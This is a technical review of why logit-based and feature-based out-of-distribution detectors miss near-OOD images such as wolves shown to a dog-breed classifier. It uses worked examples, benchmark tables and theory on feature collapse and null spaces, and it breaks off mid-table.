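# Why logit-based and gradient-based detectors miss near-out-of-distribution inputs, and how failure rates vary across detectors

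## Near-OOD data, detector scores and how failure is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them is right. An OOD detector also decides whether to accept the image. Depending on the application, the system may respond to a rejection by calling in a person, steering a machine to a safe state, or withholding the prediction (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

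For a classifier trained on dog breeds, including huskies, a new photograph of a husky is in-distribution (ID) because it comes from the same distribution and classes as the training data. Photographs of a wolf and a printed circuit are both out-of-distribution (OOD), so any breed the classifier names for them is wrong. The wolf is near-OOD because its class is unseen but semantically close to the trained ones, and its muzzle, ears and coat resemble a husky's. The circuit is far-OOD because it resembles no dog. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, describe current detectors as mature on far-OOD inputs but still weak on near-OOD ones.

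The formal definition of OOD does not depend on how close an input is to the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, defines OOD through the joint density p(x, y) of images x and labels y. A distribution is OOD if practically all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. The wolf meets this condition as fully as the circuit does, because no training pair has the label "wolf", however many of the huskies look like wolves. Much of the difficulty of near-OOD detection comes from the fact that the detector receives only x, not y.

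### New classes and changed appearances

A wolf shown to the breed classifier is a case of semantic shift, where the input belongs to a new class. Under covariate shift, the input looks different but still belongs to a known class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The correct label for a husky photographed at night is still one of the classifier's classes, so a good detector should let the image through.

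*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, $P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x)$, while the relation of label to image, $P(y|x)$, stays fixed. Under semantic shift, the training and test sets have no labels in common. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which any difference between $P_{train}(Y)$ and $P_{test}(Y)$ counts as semantic shift. By that definition, a test set with a higher proportion of poodles than the training set would qualify even if it contained no new breeds. Of the two, the stricter definition fits near-OOD detection.

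Even the strict version leaves some cases ambiguous. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier with two classes, dog and vehicle. It may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat, though formally a new class, looks more like an unusual animal. They also distinguish two goals that the literature often mixes. New-class detection, which near-OOD failure rates measure, treats an input as OOD if its class is not on the classifier's list. Failure detection instead treats any input the classifier gets wrong as OOD, so a husky that the model takes for a malamute should be flagged.

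### The usual test sets

Researchers test detectors by training a classifier on one image collection and showing it images from others. The small-scale standard is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the near-OOD collections for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, and TinyImageNet, from which they removed 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR. Both show single objects, as CIFAR-10 does, whereas the far-OOD collections show digits, textures and scenery. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from the same parent collection, so differences in image processing give a detector little help in telling them apart.

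In larger-scale experiments, the classifier is trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Five datasets serve as its OOD tests, and Shin and Kim still used these five in 2026.

| Test set | Contents | Role |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, chosen by distance in the WordNet tree of concepts | near |
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes, each image checked by hand for ImageNet-1K objects | near |
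| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species | far |
| Textures | 5,640 images of 47 kinds of pattern | far |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 varied photographs that human labellers judged to be OOD | far |

Deciding whether an image is OOD can require fine distinctions. Under the rules Bitterwolf and colleagues used to build NINCO, a northern elephant seal lies outside ImageNet's class "sea lion", but a Sumatran orangutan cannot count as OOD because the class "orangutan" could include it. Several older test sets contain objects from ImageNet classes, which distorts the failure rates measured on them. Yang and colleagues built another near-OOD set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 ImageNet-21K classes. This set minimizes covariate shift because ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K share a collection process.

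The CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks define "near" and "far" differently. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by what the images show. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes cover so much that semantic distance is hard to judge, they grouped the sets by detector performance and called the hard ones near. Detectors' worse results on ImageNet's near sets are therefore partly a product of how the sets were labelled, though WordNet provides independent grounds for calling SSB-hard near.

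### From image to decision

Most of the detectors in these comparisons are post-hoc: they score inputs with an already trained classifier and do not retrain it. To see what they have to work with, follow one image through the network. The backbone, which is everything up to the last layer, turns the image into a vector of features h. Common backbones are ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. A final linear layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. The result is one number per class, the logits:

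$$z = Wh + b$$

In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, h has 2,048 entries and z has 1,000. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$. A detector uses some of these quantities to compute a single number, the score S(x), and compares it with a threshold τ. Throughout, a higher score means a more in-distribution input, so the detector accepts x if S(x) ≥ τ and flags it otherwise. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, which only reverses the comparison.

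Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point to two natural places to take a score from, the logits and the features. Three of the commonest scores use the logits. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the usual baseline, is the classifier's confidence in its own prediction. MaxLogit skips the softmax, and the energy score combines all the logits in one sum:

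$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k p_k \qquad S_{\text{MaxLogit}} = \max_k z_k \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) writes energy with a minus sign in front. The version above drops the sign so that higher scores indicate ID inputs. This version is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, about 6.9 for ImageNet-1K.

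Some invented logits for a classifier with three breeds (husky, malamute, poodle) make the difference visible.

| Image | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 7, 5, 1 | 0.88 | 7 | 7.13 |
| Wolf | 6, 4, 0 | 0.88 | 6 | 6.13 |
| Printed circuit | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 2.14 |

All three scores rank the circuit lowest. The wolf's logits are the husky's with 1 subtracted from each, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so MSP is the same for both animals. MaxLogit and energy differ between them in this example, but the formulas don't guarantee that real near-OOD images have lower logits than real ID images, so that has to be tested empirically.

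The Mahalanobis score (MDS, for Mahalanobis distance score) leaves the logits out. Before deployment the detector computes, from the training data, the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of every class c and a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how features spread around those means. A new input's score is minus its squared distance to the closest class mean:

$$S_{\text{MDS}} = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

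The inverse of Σ rescales each direction according to how much the training features vary along it. Suppose they have a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another, with no correlation between them. A step of length 1 away from the class mean then adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 4 in the second. The distance therefore grows fastest in directions where the training features vary least, and a wolf may not differ from a husky in those directions.

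Other detectors modify these ideas or add a source of information. The table lists the ones that recur in the literature, grouped by the part of the classifier they use (their score family).

| Family | Detector | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | MSP | the largest softmax probability |
| Logits | MaxLogit | the largest logit |
| Logits | Energy | the log of the summed exponentials of all logits |
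| Logits | GEN | a generalised entropy of the softmax probabilities |
| Reshaped activations | ReAct | a logit score after a cap on large feature values |
| Reshaped activations | ASH | a logit score after removal of most late-layer activations and simplification of the rest |
| Reshaped activations | DICE | a logit score after removal of many weights in the last layer |
| Gradients | ODIN | softmax confidence after temperature scaling and a small gradient-based change to the input |
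| Gradients | GradNorm | the size of a gradient at the last layer's weights, for a loss that compares the softmax output with a uniform one |
| Feature distances | Mahalanobis (MDS) | closeness to the nearest class mean, scaled by covariance |
| Feature distances | Relative Mahalanobis (RMDS) | the same, corrected by a background distance from one Gaussian fitted to all classes together |
| Feature distances | KNN | closeness to the nearest training features |
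| Combination | ViM | the logits together with the part of the features outside the main subspace of the training data |

Yang and colleagues draw the lines differently, counting ReAct and ASH as feature-based because both operate on the features. But after reshaping the features, these detectors pass them through the last layer and score the resulting logits, so they also lose whatever that layer discards. ODIN is another borderline case, because its final score is a softmax probability and it uses the gradient only to change the input.

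### Measuring failure

A score is useful to the extent that it is higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. To illustrate the standard ways of measuring this, suppose a detector gives five dogs the scores 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and five wolves the scores 7.5, 5, 3, 2 and 1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the ranking over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Five dogs and five wolves make 25 pairs. The dogs with scores of 9 and 8 score higher than all five wolves, those with 7 and 6 score higher than four each, and the last dog scores higher than three. The dog therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%, and a value below 50% means that OOD inputs tend to score higher than ID inputs.

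*How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) defines FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, as the share of OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Accepting four of the five dogs would reach only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 4, the score of the lowest-scoring dog. Two of the five wolves, scoring 7.5 and 5, also pass, so FPR95 is 40% and the detection rate, which is 100% minus FPR95, is 60%.

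The two measures can disagree. If the last dog's score drops from 4 to 0.5 and the other scores stay the same, AUROC falls only to 72%, because the dog still outscores the wolf in 18 of the 25 pairs. But the threshold must drop to 0.5 to keep that dog, so every wolf passes and the detection rate is zero. FPR95 depends heavily on the ID inputs with the lowest scores, such as a blurred husky or a rare breed, while AUROC gives them no special weight. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) simulated three detectors with the same AUROC of 84.7% whose FPR95 ranged from 46% to 63%.

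Detection rates also need a baseline, which is 5% when the threshold is set to accept 95% of dogs. A detector that ignores the image and assigns a random score between 0 and 1 would accept 95% of dogs with a threshold of 0.05. Wolves would get scores from the same range, so the detector would also flag about 5% of them, or 50 out of 1,000. A detection rate of 8% is therefore barely better than chance, and a rate of 2% is worse than chance because the detector flags dogs more often than wolves.

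Published FPR95 values may not be comparable, because authors disagree about which class to treat as positive. Becktor and colleagues list papers on both sides that cite one another without mentioning the difference. If OOD inputs are the positives, the threshold has to catch 95% of the wolves, and FPR95 is the share of dogs that the detector also flags. On the original ten scores, catching all five wolves means flagging everything up to 7.5. That range includes three of the five dogs, so FPR95 rises from 40% to 60%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

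The choice also matters in practice, because developers can set a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs using ID data alone, before deployment, whereas a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs depends on which OOD inputs appear. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that benchmarks in effect retune the second threshold for every test set, which no deployed system can do.

The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) counted ID inputs as positive, and version 1.5 reversed this. Shin and Kim build on the code of version 1.5 and call ID inputs negatives, so their FPR95 values probably follow the reversed convention, in which case subtracting them from 100% would not give a detection rate. The choice of positive class does not affect their AUROC values or those of Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues group the OOD sets for CIFAR-100 into near and far by image content, yet with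 a ResNet-18, MSP had a higher AUROC on the near sets (80.3%) than on the far ones (77.8%).

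## Differences the features miss or the final layer discards

A post-hoc detector works with numbers the classifier computed for another purpose, so it can flag a wolf only if those numbers differ between wolves and huskies. The backbone may give both animals the same features h, or it may give them different features that the final layer turns into the same logits z. A detector that uses h has access to differences the final layer discards, but not to those the backbone misses.

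### What training leaves out of the features

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, which depends only on the probability $p_y$ assigned to the correct class $y$. Features that separate a poodle's curly coat from a husky's straight one reduce this loss, but also separating dogs from wolves does not reduce it further, because the training set contains no wolves.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this failure by training a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck), which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then testing it on dogs. Features common to furry animals are enough to separate cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs share those features. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely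 above chance.

This result alone does not prove that the features lack the difference. The plot shows two directions out of 512, and the Mahalanobis score may give the useful ones too little weight. But there is a theoretical reason to expect a real loss. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, divide the content of an image into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which mark the whole training set off from other images and are statistically independent of the class features. For a breed classifier, whatever all dogs have in common would be a domain feature. They model training as the minimisation of

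$$L = I(x;h) - \beta\, I(h;y)$$

Here the mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other, and β is the weight given to bits about the label. Suppose h holds 3 bits about the breed and 2 bits about domain features, with β = 2. Then L = 5 − 6 = −1. Without the 2 domain bits, L = 3 − 6 = −3, which is lower. More generally, by the theorem, a representation that minimises L and keeps everything relevant to the label holds no information about the domain features.

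Real networks minimise cross-entropy, not L, and the paper acknowledges that full compression may not happen in practice. The theorem's independence condition also limits what it implies for near-OOD inputs, because only differences that do not help separate the known classes are at risk of being lost. For example, if wolves have longer muzzles than most dogs, and muzzle length also helps to tell a husky from a pug, training will preserve muzzle length.

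Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured how far the compression goes. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on eight narrow datasets, among them satellite images, tissue slides and yoga poses, and computed the effective rank of the features:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over k directions, the effective rank is k. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, yet on six of the eight datasets the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The exceptions were rocks (62 times) and garbage (13 times), where images of a single class vary a great deal. Starting from a network with broad features did not prevent the collapse, because the effective rank fell as fine-tuning went on.

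Some of the signal still survived. In 38 of 40 data splits, OOD features had on average more of their length outside the main class directions than ID features did. The narrow datasets are also an extreme case. ImageNet's classes cover so many kinds of scene that features that distinguish domains often also help separate classes, so training is more likely to keep them.

Li and colleagues estimated how much ID/OOD information is missing from the features of ImageNet classifiers by training an oracle, a linear classifier, on labelled ID and OOD features and testing it on held-out examples of both. Real detectors don't have those labels, so a detector is unlikely to separate the two groups if the oracle can't. They applied this test to ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the OOD sets. The oracle still confused many ID and OOD images on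 the harder sets.

They then extended the comparison to twelve models, the largest of which was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a transformer trained on 142 million images without class labels. Its oracle still had an error (100% minus AUROC) of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and across the twelve models this error fell very slowly with scale. Li and colleagues call the error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because the oracle can draw only a flat boundary through feature space and a curved one might do better. The error is still a useful estimate of what the features lack, even in a model far larger than the usual test backbones.

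### Differences that are present but hard to find

The oracle's error accounts for only part of the failures. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle consistently had a higher AUROC than the best of six detectors on the same model (Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, MSP, MaxLogit, energy and ViM). The features therefore contained some differences between known and unseen classes that the detectors failed to use.

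An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose husky features vary around their mean in 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. Wolf features vary in the same way, but their mean is shifted by 2 along one direction. Three ways of scoring the same features give very different results:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the shifted direction, with the sign of the shift known | 92% |
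| Distance from the husky mean along that direction only | 86% |
| Distance from the husky mean in all 100 directions | about 58% |

The shift adds 4 to a squared distance that averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so variation in the 99 directions where the animals do not differ masks the difference in the remaining one.

Li and colleagues tested the same effect on real features. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC for the Mahalanobis score. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and nearly closed the gap to the oracle for the ViTs.

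Selecting the components requires OOD examples, and the selection did not carry over to other kinds of OOD data. With a ViT-S/16, the 32 components found using ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone. On ImageNet-OOD they helped with the ResNets, but with the ViTs they gave negligible gains or did worse than plain Mahalanobis.

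*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proved that when the ID and OOD features have the same covariance Σ and their means differ by Δ, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis score fitted to the ID data depends only on the length $\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\rVert$, not on the direction of the shift. In the example above, the wolves could differ from the huskies along any of the 100 directions and the AUROC would still be about 58%. A detector could learn which direction to use from labelled wolves, but not from huskies alone.

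Balachandran also measured this gap in three transformer models, on images, text and scanned documents. The procedure disables 25 random sets of attention heads in turn and records the model's responses as 77 numbers. A supervised linear classifier using those numbers separated ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC of 87% to 100% across 19 settings without the benchmark leak that prompted the study. Detectors fitted only to ID data usually did worse.

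| ID data and OOD data | Supervised reader | Mahalanobis on the same 77 numbers | Best of Mahalanobis and KNN on the model's embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 99.9% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| Office documents, unseen class "memo" | 98.5% | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| Office documents, unseen class "résumé" | 99.2% | 88.8% | 88.3% |
| Newsgroup posts, unseen class "Mac hardware" | 88.2% | 59.5% | 57.1% |
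| SST-2, AG News (noise added instead of disabled heads) | 91.8% | 79.9% | 94.0% |

"Decodable but not detectable" fairly describes the Mac hardware posts, where the best detector was 28.7 points behind the reader. It overstates the memo result, since an AUROC of 93.7% is good detection. Most near-OOD gaps were between 2 and 10 points, and in the last row a detector beat the reader. But the reader and that detector used different inputs, because the 77 numbers come from 26 passes through the model and the embedding comes from one. The experiment therefore supports the general pattern but doesn't measure how much information the ordinary features contain.

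Researchers have proposed opposite corrections for the weighting. Balachandran found that the 10% of directions with the highest variance held on average 86% to 94% of the difference between ID and OOD data. Mahalanobis distance gives those directions the least weight. Partly replacing Σ with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally, improved the AUROC in most settings, by up to 8 points. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-OOD. *Beyond the Class Subspace* instead analyses differences in low-variance directions, which an equally weighted distance such as that of KNN misses. Both analyses can be right for their own data, but a developer with only ID examples cannot tell which one applies to the next unseen class.

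Broader features do not remove this problem. *Domain Feature Collapse* tested a KNN score on the features of a DINOv2 model not trained on the narrow datasets. FPR95 was 0.9% for images from other domains but 79.7% for unseen classes from the same domain (near-OOD). A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the narrow data did worse on other domains (38.9%) and better on unseen classes (61.8%). The 2026 paper from the same group attributes DINOv2's near-OOD failure to a lack of class structure in its features. Li's oracle makes that doubtful, at least for ImageNet, where a linear reader of DINOv2 features could recover most of the difference. More likely, KNN distance mixes the few relevant directions with many irrelevant ones.

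### What the final layer discards

Suppose the features do differ, and a wolf has features h + δ where a husky has h. The wolf's logits are

$$W(h+\delta)+b = z + W\delta$$

If Wδ = 0, the two animals have identical logits. The vectors δ with this property form the null space of W. With d features and C classes, the null space has d − rank(W) dimensions, which is at least d − C because the rank cannot exceed C. A classifier with more features than classes therefore always has a nonzero null space.

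A classifier with three features and two classes, husky and malamute, is small enough to check by hand. Let the bias be zero and

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&1\\-1&2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wh=\begin{pmatrix}5\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The vector (1, 1, −1) lies in the null space, because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. Adding it twice to the husky's features gives (4, 3, 0), but the logits are still 5 and 2, so no score computed from the logits can distinguish the two inputs.

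Softmax discards one more direction, since it depends only on the differences between logits. A constant c added to every logit cancels in softmax but not in energy:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \log\sum_j e^{z_j+c}=c+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

In the small classifier, the vector (1, 1, 2) adds 3 to both logits. Subtracting it from the husky's features gives the last row below.

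| Input | Features | Distance from the husky | Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 5, 2 | 0.95 | 5.05 |
| Wolf that differs in the null space | 4, 3, 0 | 3.46 | 5, 2 | 0.95 | 5.05 |
| Wolf that differs by a constant in all logits | 1, 0, 0 | 2.45 | 2, −1 | 0.95 | 2.05 |

A detector based on feature distance could flag either wolf. Energy could flag only the last one, and MSP neither.

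In a trained network, the advantage of energy over MSP may be smaller than this example suggests. Each singular value σ of W has a corresponding direction in feature space, and a step of length 1 along that direction moves the logit vector by a distance σ. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that in many backbones the direction softmax ignores almost coincides with the one that has the smallest non-zero singular value. A unit step along it changes each of the C logits, and hence the energy, by only $\sigma/\sqrt{C}$, which is about $\sigma/32$ for ImageNet-1K.

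In *FEVER-OOD*, Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues analysed these weak directions for the energy score in general. Along the null space, OOD features can lie any distance from ID features and still have the same energy. For a displacement of length r perpendicular to the null space, the smallest possible change in the logit vector is $r\,\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero singular value. Energy can't change by more than the logit vector moves, so with $\sigma_{\min}$ = 0.05, an OOD input whose features are 10 units from a husky's can have an energy within 0.5 of the husky's. The derivation shows that such inputs are possible, but not that wolves or other real near-OOD images lie in those directions.

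*Beyond the Class Subspace* gives a related bound for whole sets of inputs. Let D be the average distance by which energy scores would have to move to turn the ID distribution into the OOD one. Under the paper's conditions,

$$D \le \lVert W\rVert\,\varepsilon + \eta\,\tau$$

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, ε measures how much ID and OOD features differ within the main class directions, τ bounds the typical length of the feature component outside those directions, and η measures how strongly W acts on that component. With ‖W‖ = 1, ε = 0.1, η = 0.05 and τ = 2, the energies differ by at most 0.2 on average. W doesn't need an exact null space for this, only a weak response to the outside component. The bound doesn't determine how many inputs a detector misses, because a gap of 0.2 is large if ID energies vary by 0.05 but negligible if they vary by 5.

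Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split the features in another way, along the weight vector w of the predicted class:

$$h_{\parallel}=\frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,\qquad h_{\perp}=h-h_{\parallel}$$

The parallel part alone determines the predicted class's logit. The detector CORE measures confidence with the energy score. It scores the residual $h_{\perp}$ separately, by the cosine of the angle between $h_{\perp}$ and the average residual of training images from the predicted class. A husky's residual should point in roughly the same direction as other huskies' residuals, even if its logits match a wolf's.

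The paper describes the residual as the part that the classifier discards, but that is true only for the predicted class's logit. In the small classifier, the husky's residual of (0.33, 1.83, 1.17) adds nothing to the husky logit but adds 4.5 to the malamute logit, which the parallel part then lowers to 2. For a ResNet-50, the residual can vary in 2,047 dimensions. These include the null space, which must have at least about half that many. The wolf at (4, 3, 0) has the same parallel part as the husky, but the cosine between their residuals is only 0.68.

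The residual contains substantial information of its own. The table compares the AUROC of the energy and residual scores, averaged over eight OOD sets, some near and some far.

| Classifier | Energy alone | Residual alone |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% |
| WideResNet-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% |
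| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% |

These averages don't show how useful the residual is for near-OOD inputs. With Swin-B, adding the residual to energy raised the AUROC from 79.1% to 83.1% on SSB-hard and from 84.4% to 90.9% on NINCO. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, adding it lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 79.2% to 77.4%. Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute such drops to unseen classes so close to the known ones that their residuals point in the same directions.

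### Limits of the null-space account

The null space can't be a general explanation, because some classifiers need not have one. With 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, a ResNet-50 has a null space of at least 1,048 dimensions, but a ViT-B/16 has only 768 features. If its weight matrix has rank 768, the only vector with Wδ = 0 is zero, and the logits determine the features exactly:

$$h=W^{+}(z-b)$$

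where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of W. The final layer then loses nothing, and a linear oracle could in principle do as well with the 1,000 logits as with the features. Yet energy had a lower average AUROC on the ViT-B/16 than on the ResNet-50 in the table above.

The score itself can cause much of the information loss in such a model, because it reduces 1,000 logits to one number. For a small change δ in the features, energy changes by approximately $p^\top W\delta$, where p is the vector of softmax probabilities. Any small step perpendicular to $W^\top p$ therefore leaves energy almost unchanged, and such steps span 767 of the 768 feature dimensions. A husky and a wolf may have clearly different logits but nearly the same energy. This does not explain why unfamiliar classes so often receive confident logits, which involves the difference between uncertainty about a label and evidence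 that an input is OOD.

Even a large null space may hold little of what separates near-OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. Zöngür and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 by comparing the direction of each image's feature vector with those of training images' feature vectors. They used either the whole vector or one of two parts. The part that strongly affects the logits contains the directions with large singular values, and the part that weakly affects them contains the null space and the directions with small singular values.

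| Features used | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Part with a strong effect on the logits | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| All features | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Part with a weak effect on the logits | 67.5% | 92.7% |
| Exact null space only | 66.4% | 92.2% |

The directions that the final layer discards (its null space) were the most informative for far-OOD inputs and the least informative for near-OOD inputs. Energy, which does not use the null space, reached 75.9% on the same near-OOD sets. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training leaves the discarded directions much as they were in the randomly initialised network, because changes along them do not affect the loss. Features along these directions might well respond to a circuit board but hardly at all to the difference between a husky and a wolf.

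Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried to remove the null space by inserting a narrower linear layer before the final one. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best version with 100 features left lowered the average FPR95 from 39.3% to 36.5%. On CIFAR-10, one model's FPR95 fell from 33.7% to 28.2% when it kept 96 features and was trained with an extra term that raised the smallest singular value, but rose to 37.6% when it kept only ten features. Most of the test images were far-OOD, so these results are weak evidence about near-OOD inputs. Because two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single matrix, the network also still discards at least as many directions of the original features as before. Any gain must come from how training changes the features or the directions W preserves.

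### What a score on the features can recover

The limit on any score computed from h can be stated exactly. Let P and Q be the distributions of ID and OOD features. Their total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same region of feature space. A detector flags all inputs whose features fall in some region, and at the usual threshold that region contains 5% of the ID inputs. It therefore contains at most 5% + TV(P, Q) of the OOD inputs:

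$$\text{detection rate} \le 5\% + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

This holds for Mahalanobis, KNN, ViM, energy and any future score. If wolves and huskies have the same distribution of features, the bound is 5%, which is what a random score achieves. Raising the bound requires different features, from an earlier layer, another network or a different kind of training.

The same bound applies to the logits, whose total variation distance can't exceed that of the features. On a ResNet-50, the logits' total variation distance may be much smaller. A feature-based detector can then recover differences that every logit score must miss, if its distance measure gives them enough weight. On a ViT-B/16 whose final-layer weight matrix has rank 768, the two total variation distances are equal, so switching from a logit score to a feature score adds no information and only changes how the existing information is weighted.

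## Why logit scores accept unfamiliar classes with confidence

The logits of a ViT-B/16 can retain all the information in its features, yet the energy score still misses many near-OOD inputs on that model, so lost information can't be the whole explanation. Part of the problem is that logit scores measure doubt about which known class an image belongs to, while a detector must determine whether it belongs to any of them.

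Li and colleagues call these two quantities label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty. The probability that an image x belongs to a known class k is a product that separates them:

$$P(k \mid x) = P(\text{known} \mid x)\; P(k \mid x, \text{known})$$

Every training image belongs to a known class, so P(known | x) is always 1 during training and the classifier learns only P(k | x, known), which the softmax output estimates. A detector that thresholds the maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses this estimate as a substitute for P(known | x). However, P(known | x) is 0 for a wolf whatever the softmax output is, and it is 1 for a blurred photograph that might show a husky or a malamute, although neither breed gets much more than half of the probability.

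### A clear dog, a wolf and an ambiguous dog

This example reuses the classifier with three breeds and adds a blurred husky to the inputs. The logits are invented and are listed in the order husky, malamute, poodle.

| Image | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear husky | 9, 3, 1 | 0.997 | 9 | 9.00 | accept |
| Wolf | 7, 4, 0 | 0.95 | 7 | 7.05 | flag |
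| Blurred husky | 5, 4.8, 0 | 0.55 | 5 | 5.60 | accept |

The wolf scores between the two dogs on MSP, MaxLogit and energy. With an MSP threshold of 0.9, the detector wrongly accepts the wolf and wrongly flags the blurred husky. A threshold of 0.97 flags both the wolf and the blurred husky, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts everything. No threshold on any of the three scores accepts both dogs and flags the wolf.

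The number of ambiguous dogs also affects how many wolves pass. Suppose that 10 of 100 dogs are ambiguous, with an MSP of about 0.55, and the other 90 are as clear as the first husky. A threshold that accepts 95 dogs must accept five ambiguous ones, so it has to be about 0.55, and every wolf with an MSP of 0.95 passes. If only 4 of the 100 dogs are ambiguous, the developer can reject all four and set the threshold at 0.99, which also rejects those wolves, even though their scores are the same as before.

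Better estimates of the classifier's uncertainty would not solve this. Bayesian methods try to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data, and some researchers consider it the right signal for OOD detection. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty vanishes with unlimited ID data, even though unseen classes still exist. They fitted a Bayesian final layer to the features of a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

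### Why near-OOD inputs get high logits

A wolf often doesn't get a low MSP, although it would if the classifier spread its probability fairly evenly across the breeds. The reason is how the classifier computes logits. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a bias. For example, a classifier might have features that respond to pointed ears, a thick coat, a white face mask and long legs. For the husky class, their weights are 3, 3, 2 and 0, and the bias is 0. The weight for long legs is 0 because leg length does not help to tell these breeds apart.

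| Image | Ears | Coat | Mask | Long legs | Husky logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Wolf | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 6.8 |
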